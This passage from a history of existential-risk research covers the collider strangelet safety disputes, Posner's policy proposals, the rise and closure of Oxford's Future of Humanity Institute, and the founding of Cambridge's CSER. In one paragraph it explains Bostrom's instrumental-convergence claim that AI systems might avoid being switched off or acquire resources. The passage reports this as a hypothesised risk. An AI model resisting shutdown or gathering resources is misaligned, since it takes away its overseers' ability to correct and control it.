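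The safety teams had looked for evidence that didn't depend on theories about strangelets. Heavy nuclei travel through space as cosmic rays, some of them with more energy than anything in the collider. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they have been hitting its surface for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at all often, one should have destroyed the Moon by now, but it is still there.

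The argument has a weakness. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so anything it produces moves very fast and might break apart before it could do harm. In the CERN study *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions could end up in stars and make them explode, but astronomers see far too few exploding stars for this to be common.

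Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found problems in both teams' work. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he described possible flaws in the arguments from natural collisions but said these did not affect the theoretical case for safety. The Brookhaven team revised its paper and acknowledged that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties could invalidate all bounds of this kind. In *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study, Johnson (2009) calls the errors serious and notes that the press, which had lost interest after the first reassurances, did not return to the story.

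In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent argued more generally that the limits were not small given what was at stake. With six billion people alive, a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than the 1,000 to 10,000 that Parson gives for all asteroid impacts, and a regulator would be unlikely to license a factory with that expected death toll. The true risk was probably far below the limit, but the team had offered the limit itself as reassurance.

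Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the standard without risk specialists or representatives of the public. The Brookhaven team's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* expressly leaves open what level of risk is acceptable and how to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. Posner attempted that weighing with a rough calculation.

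Bostrom's warning about survivors also applies to the Earth's survival, and he and the physicist Max Tegmark tried to correct for it in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They reasoned that if disasters often wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed relatively late, so such disasters must be rare, and Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that one is highly unlikely to destroy life here in the next billion years. Earlier work had suggested that accelerators add at most a thousandth of the natural risk, which, combined with their result, limited the risk from accelerators to one in a trillion a year.

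In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent rejected the inference. The date of the Earth's formation is informative only if a disaster also prevents new planets from forming in the same region. This holds for vacuum decay, the expanding change in empty space that Leslie had described. A strangelet that destroys one planet does not stop others from forming later, so planets that form late are no less likely to survive than those that form early. The objection seems right, and it removes the one-in-a-trillion limit for strangelets, the danger people had actually feared at Brookhaven. Kent also doubted that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small". He had estimated elsewhere that 100 quadrillion people might live before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and on that figure the expected loss is still 100,000 lives a year.

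Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, all of FHI, drew a wider lesson from such disputes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When scientists report a very small risk, they are reporting the risk if their argument is sound. People who rely on the report also need to allow for the chance that it isn't. Suppose that a study puts a risk at 1 in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if there were one:

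(0.999 × 1 in a billion) + (0.001 × 1 in 10,000) ≈ 1 in 10 million

The overall risk is about a hundred times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. This overall risk happens to equal the probability that Posner used. Kent had found problems in both of the Brookhaven safety papers, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of error does not look pessimistic. The last number is the weak point, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and nobody has a good way to estimate how dangerous a collider would be if the argument for its safety failed. Having several independent arguments for safety would make it less likely that all of them are wrong.

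### A court for science

Posner recommended spending more on telescopes that find and track asteroids. In an article for Project Syndicate, *Coping with catastrophic risks*, he complained that NASA used only $4 million of a budget of more than $10 billion to map the large ones. He also wanted a substantial tax on greenhouse-gas emissions, mainly to encourage companies to develop cleaner technology. Most of his other proposals concerned institutions:

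- more scientific training for judges, lawyers and law students
- a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects
- a federal board with the power to forbid research that is too dangerous
- a review of the catastrophic risks of future projects for Congress
- a research centre on catastrophic risk that brings several disciplines together
- an international environmental agency, probably under the United Nations
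- an international agency against biological weapons, within the World Health Organization or Interpol
- limits on which foreign students may study certain sciences

Posner also argued for stronger police powers against bioterrorism, even if they limited civil liberties somewhat. According to Stone, he offered many of these ideas for discussion and did not expect governments to adopt them at once.

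Reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take Posner's argument. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in *The New York Times* that we would ignore the book "at (a small risk of) our (very great) peril", as excerpted by Complete Review. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a libertarian review in Mises Daily, objected both to putting a price on extinction and to giving governments more power. A hostile review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that people can resolve differences over risk only through political negotiation.

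Parson's criticism was the most thorough. He agreed that the risks were real and got too little attention, and that governments should do more about them. But he thought Posner had not shown that one method could handle all four risks. The method suits asteroids, where the only question is how to buy safety efficiently. Closing the collider would mean deciding how much risk a society should accept for knowledge, and Parson doubted that anyone would decide this by adding up dollars. On bioterrorism, Posner himself stopped calculating. He argued that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm of new restrictions, and left that harm out of his accounts. Parson was willing to accept some restrictions but didn't know whom to trust to impose them.

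Cass Sunstein, Posner's colleague at the Chicago law school, also believed that cost-benefit analysis can correct people's errors about risk. They differed over cases in which officials can't assign probabilities at all. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein argued that it can then make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, as long as this doesn't cost too much. Posner would still have asked for a range of probabilities. That may not help in a case like the collider, where a range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion supports almost any decision.

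### Economists and the field

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who cited Posner's book and thanked him for his comments, took the problem further by studying catastrophic climate change. Weitzman (2009) showed that the expected loss has no upper limit if the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls more slowly than the damage grows. A calculation like Posner's can then look precise even though its result depends on a nearly arbitrary choice about where to stop counting.

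Posner also considered his four risks one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argued that this can mislead even when every number is correct. Preventing one catastrophe uses money and also changes how much people gain from preventing the next. A society may therefore be right not to prevent all of them, even if each policy would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković included a chapter by Posner, *Public policy towards catastrophe*, in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The accelerator case became one of the standard examples in existential risk studies of how to judge a tiny probability of an enormous loss, although Kent and the physicists had started that debate before Posner's book came out.

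His way of pricing the loss had much less effect. The field's founders thought extinction was far worse than any disaster with survivors, but his method made it only about twice as costly as killing 99% of humanity. Bostrom's maxipok rule sets no price on survival. Within a year of the book's publication, Oxford opened a research institute somewhat like the centre Posner had asked for, but a philosopher ran it.

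## How did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute begin, work and end?

The money for Bostrom's institute came from James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. Martin thought humanity faced a "make or break century". Bostrom was by then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Staff later told a story about Bostrom winning Martin over at a donors' dinner. When Ough looked into it, Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner it was, and Martin had died in 2013.

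Ough, citing the Oxford Martin School's page about its founder, puts the 2005 gift at more than £70 million, the largest Oxford had received until then. (Some accounts give $150 million, which was somewhat more at the exchange rate of the time.) The gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, whose institutes mostly worked on specific problems. FHI was meant to look for long-term issues that cut across them. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). It puts the school's support up to 2012 at £1.3 million, less than 2% of Martin's gift. The first grant covered only a few people for three years.

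The institute began in 2005, though some accounts say 2003. The mistake may come from confusing it with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which opened in 2003. FHI grew up alongside the centre and shared its offices in Littlegate House. On its first website, which dates from October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Three years later, the aim given on the website was only to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions for humanity".

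### Living on human enhancement

Academic funders prefer subjects with a clear disciplinary home and a record of results. Existential risk had neither in 2005, so FHI relied partly on funding for research on human enhancement, which was easier to get. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project on the ethics and social effects of enhancement, and FHI and the Uehiro Centre took the part on improving mental abilities. By Sandberg's account, the staff did what the grant required and used the protection it gave them to work on the questions they cared about most. Bostrom and Sandberg were both transhumanists, so they were also interested in enhancement for its own sake, and it was a major subject at FHI for several years.

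Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers. One was Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience who had belonged to the same online community of Extropians as Bostrom. He arrived in January 2006 and rented a small room in Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom had the main bedroom and collected the rent. Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction had done much to inspire the field that Bostrom and Sandberg helped build.

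Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, about two a month, as well as 43 articles and book chapters and five books. Journals take months to publish a paper, so the team had probably written some of the earliest ones before the institute opened. The total is also a poor measure of the institute's work on existential risk. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, a member of the institute complained that it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work in return, and worried that private donors might then hold that work against it.

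Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from the ordinary demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and over time they faced less pressure to publish in the usual journals. In return, they accepted contracts of two or three years. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people. Sandberg estimates that about 30% of those hired received an offer to stay after their first contract.

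Some of FHI's early side projects led to work that continues today. In November 2006 FHI helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality that later gave rise to the forum LessWrong, where people still argue about AI safety. A workshop in 2007 led to a technical plan for whole brain emulation, or copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Sandberg says the subject is still small and specialised.

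### Seventeen to twenty July 2008

By 2008, global catastrophic risk was one of four linked research programmes at FHI, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website. The institute held a conference on the subject at Oxford's Saïd Business School that July. In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2008) called the subject a "neglected area" and said it wanted to increase academic interest in it. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) lists comets, supernovae, pandemics, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology, climate change, social collapse and the role of insurers among the topics. Sir Crispin Tickell, who had reviewed Rees's book sceptically, gave the opening lecture. Yudkowsky spoke twice. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg presented the argument about flawed safety studies that they published two years later.

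This conference was arguably the field's first gathering. People had met for decades to discuss nuclear war or asteroids, but here specialists on each danger listened to talks on all the others. The transhumanists also regarded it as partly theirs. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) described the organisers, Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, as the think tank's own people. The day after the conference ended, Tickell led a workshop on what governments should do (Tickell, 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*).

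Bostrom and Ćirković launched their book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, on the first evening. Rees wrote the foreword. The book has 22 chapters by 25 authors, and 13 of the chapters each cover one danger. The editors grouped these into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that causes roughly ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, so the book covers many disasters that humanity would survive. That low threshold probably made it easier to recruit experts who had never thought about extinction.

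Seth Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Leslie, Rees and Posner had each written alone, and separate groups of researchers normally studied each danger. Baum (2009) thought that studying the dangers together let people ask which was most pressing and exposed disagreements, such as whether allegedly dangerous physics experiments should go ahead. He wrote that one could "see GCR emerging as its own field of study". He also found some chapters much more authoritative than others, and thought the book's worst omissions were biodiversity loss and established methods for collecting expert opinion. He wanted a second volume about how to respond to the dangers.

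A few days after the conference, Sandberg summed it up on his blog in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008). The main existential worries were biological weapons, nanotechnological weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning disasters nobody had thought of yet. Nobody took physics disasters seriously, and participants considered climate change much milder than most of the other risks. Nuclear war had become more worrying because new simulations of nuclear winter suggested that famine would kill more people than the bombs. One proposal was to build underground refuges where people could live in isolation and later emerge to rebuild. Refuges would be expensive and would appear useless most of the time, so Robin Hanson suggested a market in refuge places, whose prices would show how worried people were.

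### Nineteen per cent

Practically all the disagreements at the conference concerned probability, according to Sandberg's post. He and Bostrom had also passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
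|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

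Unlike Bostrom's 25% or Rees's 50%, the 19% has a clear meaning, because the survey specified both the outcome and the deadline. In the table, the median chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people is the same as the median chance that it would cause extinction, which suggests participants thought a machine that could kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. They thought a natural pandemic would more likely than not kill a million people, but hardly any expected one to end the species. Nanotechnological weapons ranked first, as in Bostrom's 2002 list, but were now tied with AI.

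The survey is a weak measure of the actual danger. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank to mean zero. If ten people write 5% and ten others leave a blank to mean zero, the reported median is 5%, when it should be 2.5%. People who attend a four-day conference on catastrophe are also likely to be more worried than experts who don't.

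Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They mentioned the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind, and unpacking bias, in which people give an event a higher total probability when the ways it could happen are listed separately. Bostrom later cited the 19% figure but warned that the respondents' views did not necessarily represent those of other experts.

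Averaging many guesses doesn't remove these problems, so the survey is best read as a record of what worried one group of people in 2008. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a later study of how the field reaches its numbers, explains that a crowd's median tends towards the truth only if each person is a little more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. If people share a bias or influence one another, a larger group can be less accurate. The survey's participants had listened to the same talks, and some had written chapters of the same book. In his blog post, Sandberg wrote that merely asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

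### A chapter that got out of hand

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing until he abandoned the rest and wrote a book about AI alone, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI wound down most of its work on human enhancement. The subject still attracted academics and the public, but the staff had decided that enhancement would matter much less over the coming years than AI or catastrophic risk.

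FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke there, and participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. FHI had long considered AI one of the greatest dangers, but AI had not been central to its academic research until then.

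In the book, Bostrom returned to the danger of badly programmed superintelligence, which he had covered in one paragraph of his 2002 paper. He relied on two claims that he and Armstrong had also set out in papers. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect a very clever machine to be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals would find many of the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. A machine could therefore be dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

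*Superintelligence* was a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Ough suggests that Altman and others like him might have been less aware of how powerful AI could become if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This can't be tested, and Altman was evidently already interested in the subject. But a warning about how much power AI could offer may also attract ambitious people who want that power. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI's influence had been good.

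In its first eleven years, up to 2016, FHI received about £4.4 million from the Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors, by Sandberg's figures. In 2015 its researchers received another $1.8 million from the first round of grants made by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times the £4.4 million from FHI's early donors, and was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history at the time.

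### Forty people in Littlegate House

Most of the new money came with few conditions, whereas earlier funding had often tied FHI to its funders' interests. Amlin, for example, had paid £0.9 million for work on a risk to insurers. They rely on a few shared computer models of catastrophes, so an error in one model could hurt many companies at once. The work ended in 2015 with a method for scoring this kind of risk, and FHI then passed the subject to another Oxford institute. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

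Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff in a crowded office. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, because making AI technically safe would not ensure that companies and governments used it safely. The programme became the institute's largest team. Another group worked on biological threats. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt started a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to find a subject. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

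Several FHI papers, the earliest from 2010, dealt with questions that the founders had left open:

- Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended Bostrom's warning about survivors to the historical record, where an "anthropic shadow" makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are.
- Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) reconsidered the silence of the universe, which Hanson had explained with his Great Filter. They found that scientists know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that an almost empty universe would be no surprise. The silence is then weaker evidence that some disaster lies ahead of us.
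- Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the yearly chance that a natural disaster will kill off humanity. The limit is low enough to suggest that most of the danger comes from people.
- Bostrom (2019) proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless countries coordinate far better than they do now.

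Ord's *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks for general readers, appeared in March 2020, two weeks before Britain locked down. FHI's biological team had already warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. During the pandemic, FHI researchers built forecasts for several governments, and some helped study which public restrictions had slowed the virus. Sandberg says the resulting paper became one of the ten most cited in the history of *Science*. In 2021 Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book at the United Nations.

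### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and reports that the two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions that briefly lifted it.

Relations between FHI and the faculty had been poor for some time. The faculty valued articles in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI, in the words of its former assistant director Niel Bowerman, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Most of FHI's staff were not philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and change direction often, but he thought the faculty preferred to replace one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years. FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment.

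Staff had many stories about paperwork. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the effort it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In a more serious case, Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project early in the pandemic, wanted to extend it to the whole world and was offered a grant to pay for outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened.

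The institute was also partly to blame for this. The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail instead of its email system and for travelling without risk assessments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior manager, wrote that during his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which was badly received. In August 2021, Cotton-Barratt resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly, communicating little with staff and putting his own research ahead of the institute's standing in the university. He had meant the letter for Bostrom, the staff and some allies, but it reached the faculty. Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

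FHI's short contracts made the freeze far more damaging. An institute with permanent staff could have waited it out, but FHI's contracts kept expiring and it could rarely replace the people who left. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. FHI was no longer short of money, as much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent.

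FHI had by then moved to Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism, collapsed in a fraud that damaged the reputation of people close to the movement. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, along with an apology. In the email he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would take the remark. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

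To resolve the institute's difficulties, its leaders considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department or leaving the university. None of these plans worked, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 Lewis Hammond, a researcher, heard about the closure from an IT worker who came to ask for his computer back. The university closed FHI on 16 April.

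### Why did Oxford close it?

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. The university said in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated the statement. According to Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that his email had played no part in the decision.

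Nearly all the other evidence comes from former staff, who had reason to blame the faculty, so outsiders can't tell how the faculty would have defended the freeze. Some of its case is easy to guess, though. The philosophy faculty had to handle the contracts, grants and travel of dozens of people, most of whom did no philosophy, for an institute that disliked following the faculty's rules. It might reasonably have asked why it should employ them.

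The freeze began about two years before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so neither can have caused it, though both may have made it harder to reverse. Hostility to the subject alone is also a poor explanation, because Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had similar interests and close links to effective altruism, dealt with the same faculty, and was still running after FHI had closed. Ough describes that institute as easier for academics to recognise as ordinary scholarship. A clash over how to run a research group fits the evidence better than a dispute over ideas, although colleagues might have put up with more trouble if they had admired the ideas more.

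Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long as it grew. He is proudest that the staff worked on subjects before they became fashionable and stayed with them long enough for others to follow. He thinks such work depends more on long-term funding with few conditions than on large sums. FHI's history supports this view, since it did some of its most original work on small budgets and couldn't spend much of its largest grant.

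He also thinks that tolerance of eccentric people was essential, and that nobody could recreate the institute by copying its organisation. He may be right, but the habits he praises and the failures he regrets had much the same source. Bostrom kept meetings, plans and hierarchy to a minimum so that people could think, which left few people with the time or authority to maintain good relations with the faculty. In 2019 the staff listed threats to FHI itself, and many named administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

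### Where they went

Most of the researchers stayed in the field. By 2025 Ord was at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but has no ties to the university. His colleagues there included Fin Moorhouse, also from FHI, and the philosopher Will MacAskill, with whom he had helped to start effective altruism. Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm and was finishing a long book on what advanced civilisations could physically achieve. Armstrong had co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler continued to work on AI strategy. Dozens of other former staff had gone to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

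Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when he learned of FHI's closure. He told Ough that it was a relief and that he had had enough of academia.

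## How did Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk begin, and how did it differ?

The Cambridge centre grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared the cab with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds of survival and thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone in the software business who took the idea so seriously.

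Price's new chair was named after Bertrand Russell, who had spent his last years campaigning against nuclear war. Price already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, and had enjoyed listening to him while a doctoral student, according to *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's profile marking Price's retirement. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and the people around them, so he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. In February 2012 Tallinn gave a public lecture on AI and the future of humanity for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

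The University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012) publicly announced the plan on 25 November 2012. Price, Tallinn and Rees had come together "to propose a new centre" for extinction-level risks from technology, and advisers were signing up. Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction. He thought this was an extra danger, because the subject's reputation might keep serious researchers away from a real risk. Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability".

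Price defined existential risks more narrowly than Bostrom had. For the Cambridge founders, they were roughly catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. Price accepted that an asteroid or a huge eruption could also wipe people out, but he thought natural dangers were better studied and probably smaller. FHI researchers later used fossil evidence to support the view that natural dangers are smaller.

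Price based his own case for worrying about AI on three claims. First, the level and shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and the body has limited energy. Second, this accidental intelligence explains why humans dominate other species. Third, technology will probably let people escape these biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with similar abilities. Some critics objected that nobody can say what intelligence is. Price replied that intelligence matters because of what it does, chiefly controlling the environment, and that a machine might do this better than people even if it never wrote philosophy. He also asked sceptics what level machines could reach, such as that of fish or early mammals, and what biology did next that no machine could do.

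These claims make it plausible that such machines would change human life completely, but they give little reason to expect the change to be bad. Price said only that he saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would fare reasonably well. He hadn't seen a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism either.

### Three years before the first researchers

Cambridge dated the centre's foundation to November 2012 in a submission to a national research assessment, but to 2015 in a 2024 job notice, *Director (Fixed term)*. Both dates make sense, since the founders announced their plan in 2012 but the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

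Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director in its early years, came from Oxford, where he had run FHI's programmes on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophic risk (OpenMind, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*). According to Cambridge, he began working in its philosophy faculty in April 2015.

Much of CSER's early money came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. In an interview with the foundation, apparently recorded in 2017, Ó hÉigeartaigh said its grant paid for five postdocs, and for several senior academics to advise them, on a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. The postdocs worked on subjects such as scanning for new risks, decision theory for AI, and responsible innovation. He said traditional funders did not easily support such work. Once the project existed, the centre could use other funding to add researchers who studied synthetic biology, environmental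 tipping points and AI policy. Unlike FHI in its first years, CSER could raise most of the money it needed specifically for existential risk research.

Some of the centre's best-known activities took place before it had any postdocs. In May 2014 Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who advised the centre, helped organise a workshop on climate change and sustainability at the Vatican. In January 2015 CSER and the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers, including people from Google and DeepMind. The conference led to an open letter, which thousands of researchers have signed, calling for work on making AI safe and beneficial as well as more capable. The founders and their advisers had the reputations and contacts to do these things with hardly any staff.

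### Academic engineering

Price called his role "academic engineering". He was not an expert on AI or biology, and saw his job as building the community needed to work on these problems. He wanted it to connect academic disciplines with one another and with governments and technology companies. The advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bostrom, and Bill Sutherland, who gave guidance on species loss. The postdocs came from bioscience, law, philosophy, decision theory and environmental science.

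Rees thought Cambridge could bring leading scientists together to judge which scenarios were science fiction and which ones governments should worry about. He estimated that at most a few dozen people were thinking about extreme risks. If they reduced the probability of a disaster by even one part in a thousand, he said, they would have "more than earned" their keep.

Price did not want researchers to draw a sharp line between existential and merely catastrophic risks, because the questions on either side are very similar and a strict boundary would cut across people's interests. He still accepted Parfit's argument that extinction is far worse than near-extinction, and thought part of CSER's job was to keep reminding everybody else of this.

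The centre held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016. Many of the papers appeared in a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*. In their introduction, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that most existing research dealt with sudden "knock out" events such as asteroid impacts.

Several of the Cambridge contributors thought this focus missed important possibilities. Liu, Lauta and Maas wrote about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines through many slow, connected problems. Kareiva and Carranza worried most about how little we know about the way stresses on an ecosystem amplify one another. Research on past mass extinctions gives them some support, as it suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience before an asteroid or a volcano destroyed them.

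Aicardi and colleagues complained in the same issue that speculation about general AI was "somewhat premature" and distracted people from the specialised systems already in use. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that attention to one kind of risk need not come at the expense of another. Such speculation no longer looks premature, but part of the reply also looks weak, because a centre with a limited number of posts has to choose whom to hire.

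In 2015 a group led by Price won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a ten-year Cambridge centre devoted to AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It opened in 2016, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners, and studies the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Price explained the difference by comparing AI with a self-driving car. A car's designers want it to travel safely from A to B, but people who want AI to be safe don't yet know where B is.

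### Sorting disasters by what fails

"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" (2018) is a good example of the Cambridge method. Its six authors included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sutherland, Rees and Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher. The paper sorts risks by which critical system breaks down, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. Critical systems are those people depend on for survival, such as the food supply. Leslie had sorted dangers mainly by cause, and Bostrom by outcome.

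A volcanic winter shows how this works. Around 70,000 years ago the human population may have fallen to between 3,000 and 10,000, possibly because of the Toba eruption, though scientists dispute the timing, the size of the fall and the volcano's part in it. An eruption on that scale today would throw sulphur high into the atmosphere, forming a haze that reflects sunlight. The ground would cool and harvests would fail, so the critical system is the food supply.

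High winds would carry the haze around the world and damage countries far from the volcano. Trade could spread the harm further, because if exporting countries kept their grain at home, people could go hungry even where the weather had hardly changed. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption of this size, so most failures of prevention would be failures to prepare, such as governments storing too little food, never testing ways to produce it with little sunlight, or having no agreement about sharing what was left.

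Much of this would also be true of a nuclear winter, with soot in place of the haze, and of an asteroid impact that filled the air with dust. A list arranged by cause would put these dangers in separate entries for geologists, military analysts and astronomers. Grouping them by critical system makes it obvious that the same food reserves would help in all three cases. Someone who assesses each danger separately, as Posner did, could easily miss this. Suppose a food programme costs $3 billion a year, and its expected annual benefits are $1 billion against eruptions, $2 billion against nuclear winter and $0.5 billion against asteroids. The programme costs more than its benefits against any one danger, but it is worth buying because the benefits add up to $3.5 billion.

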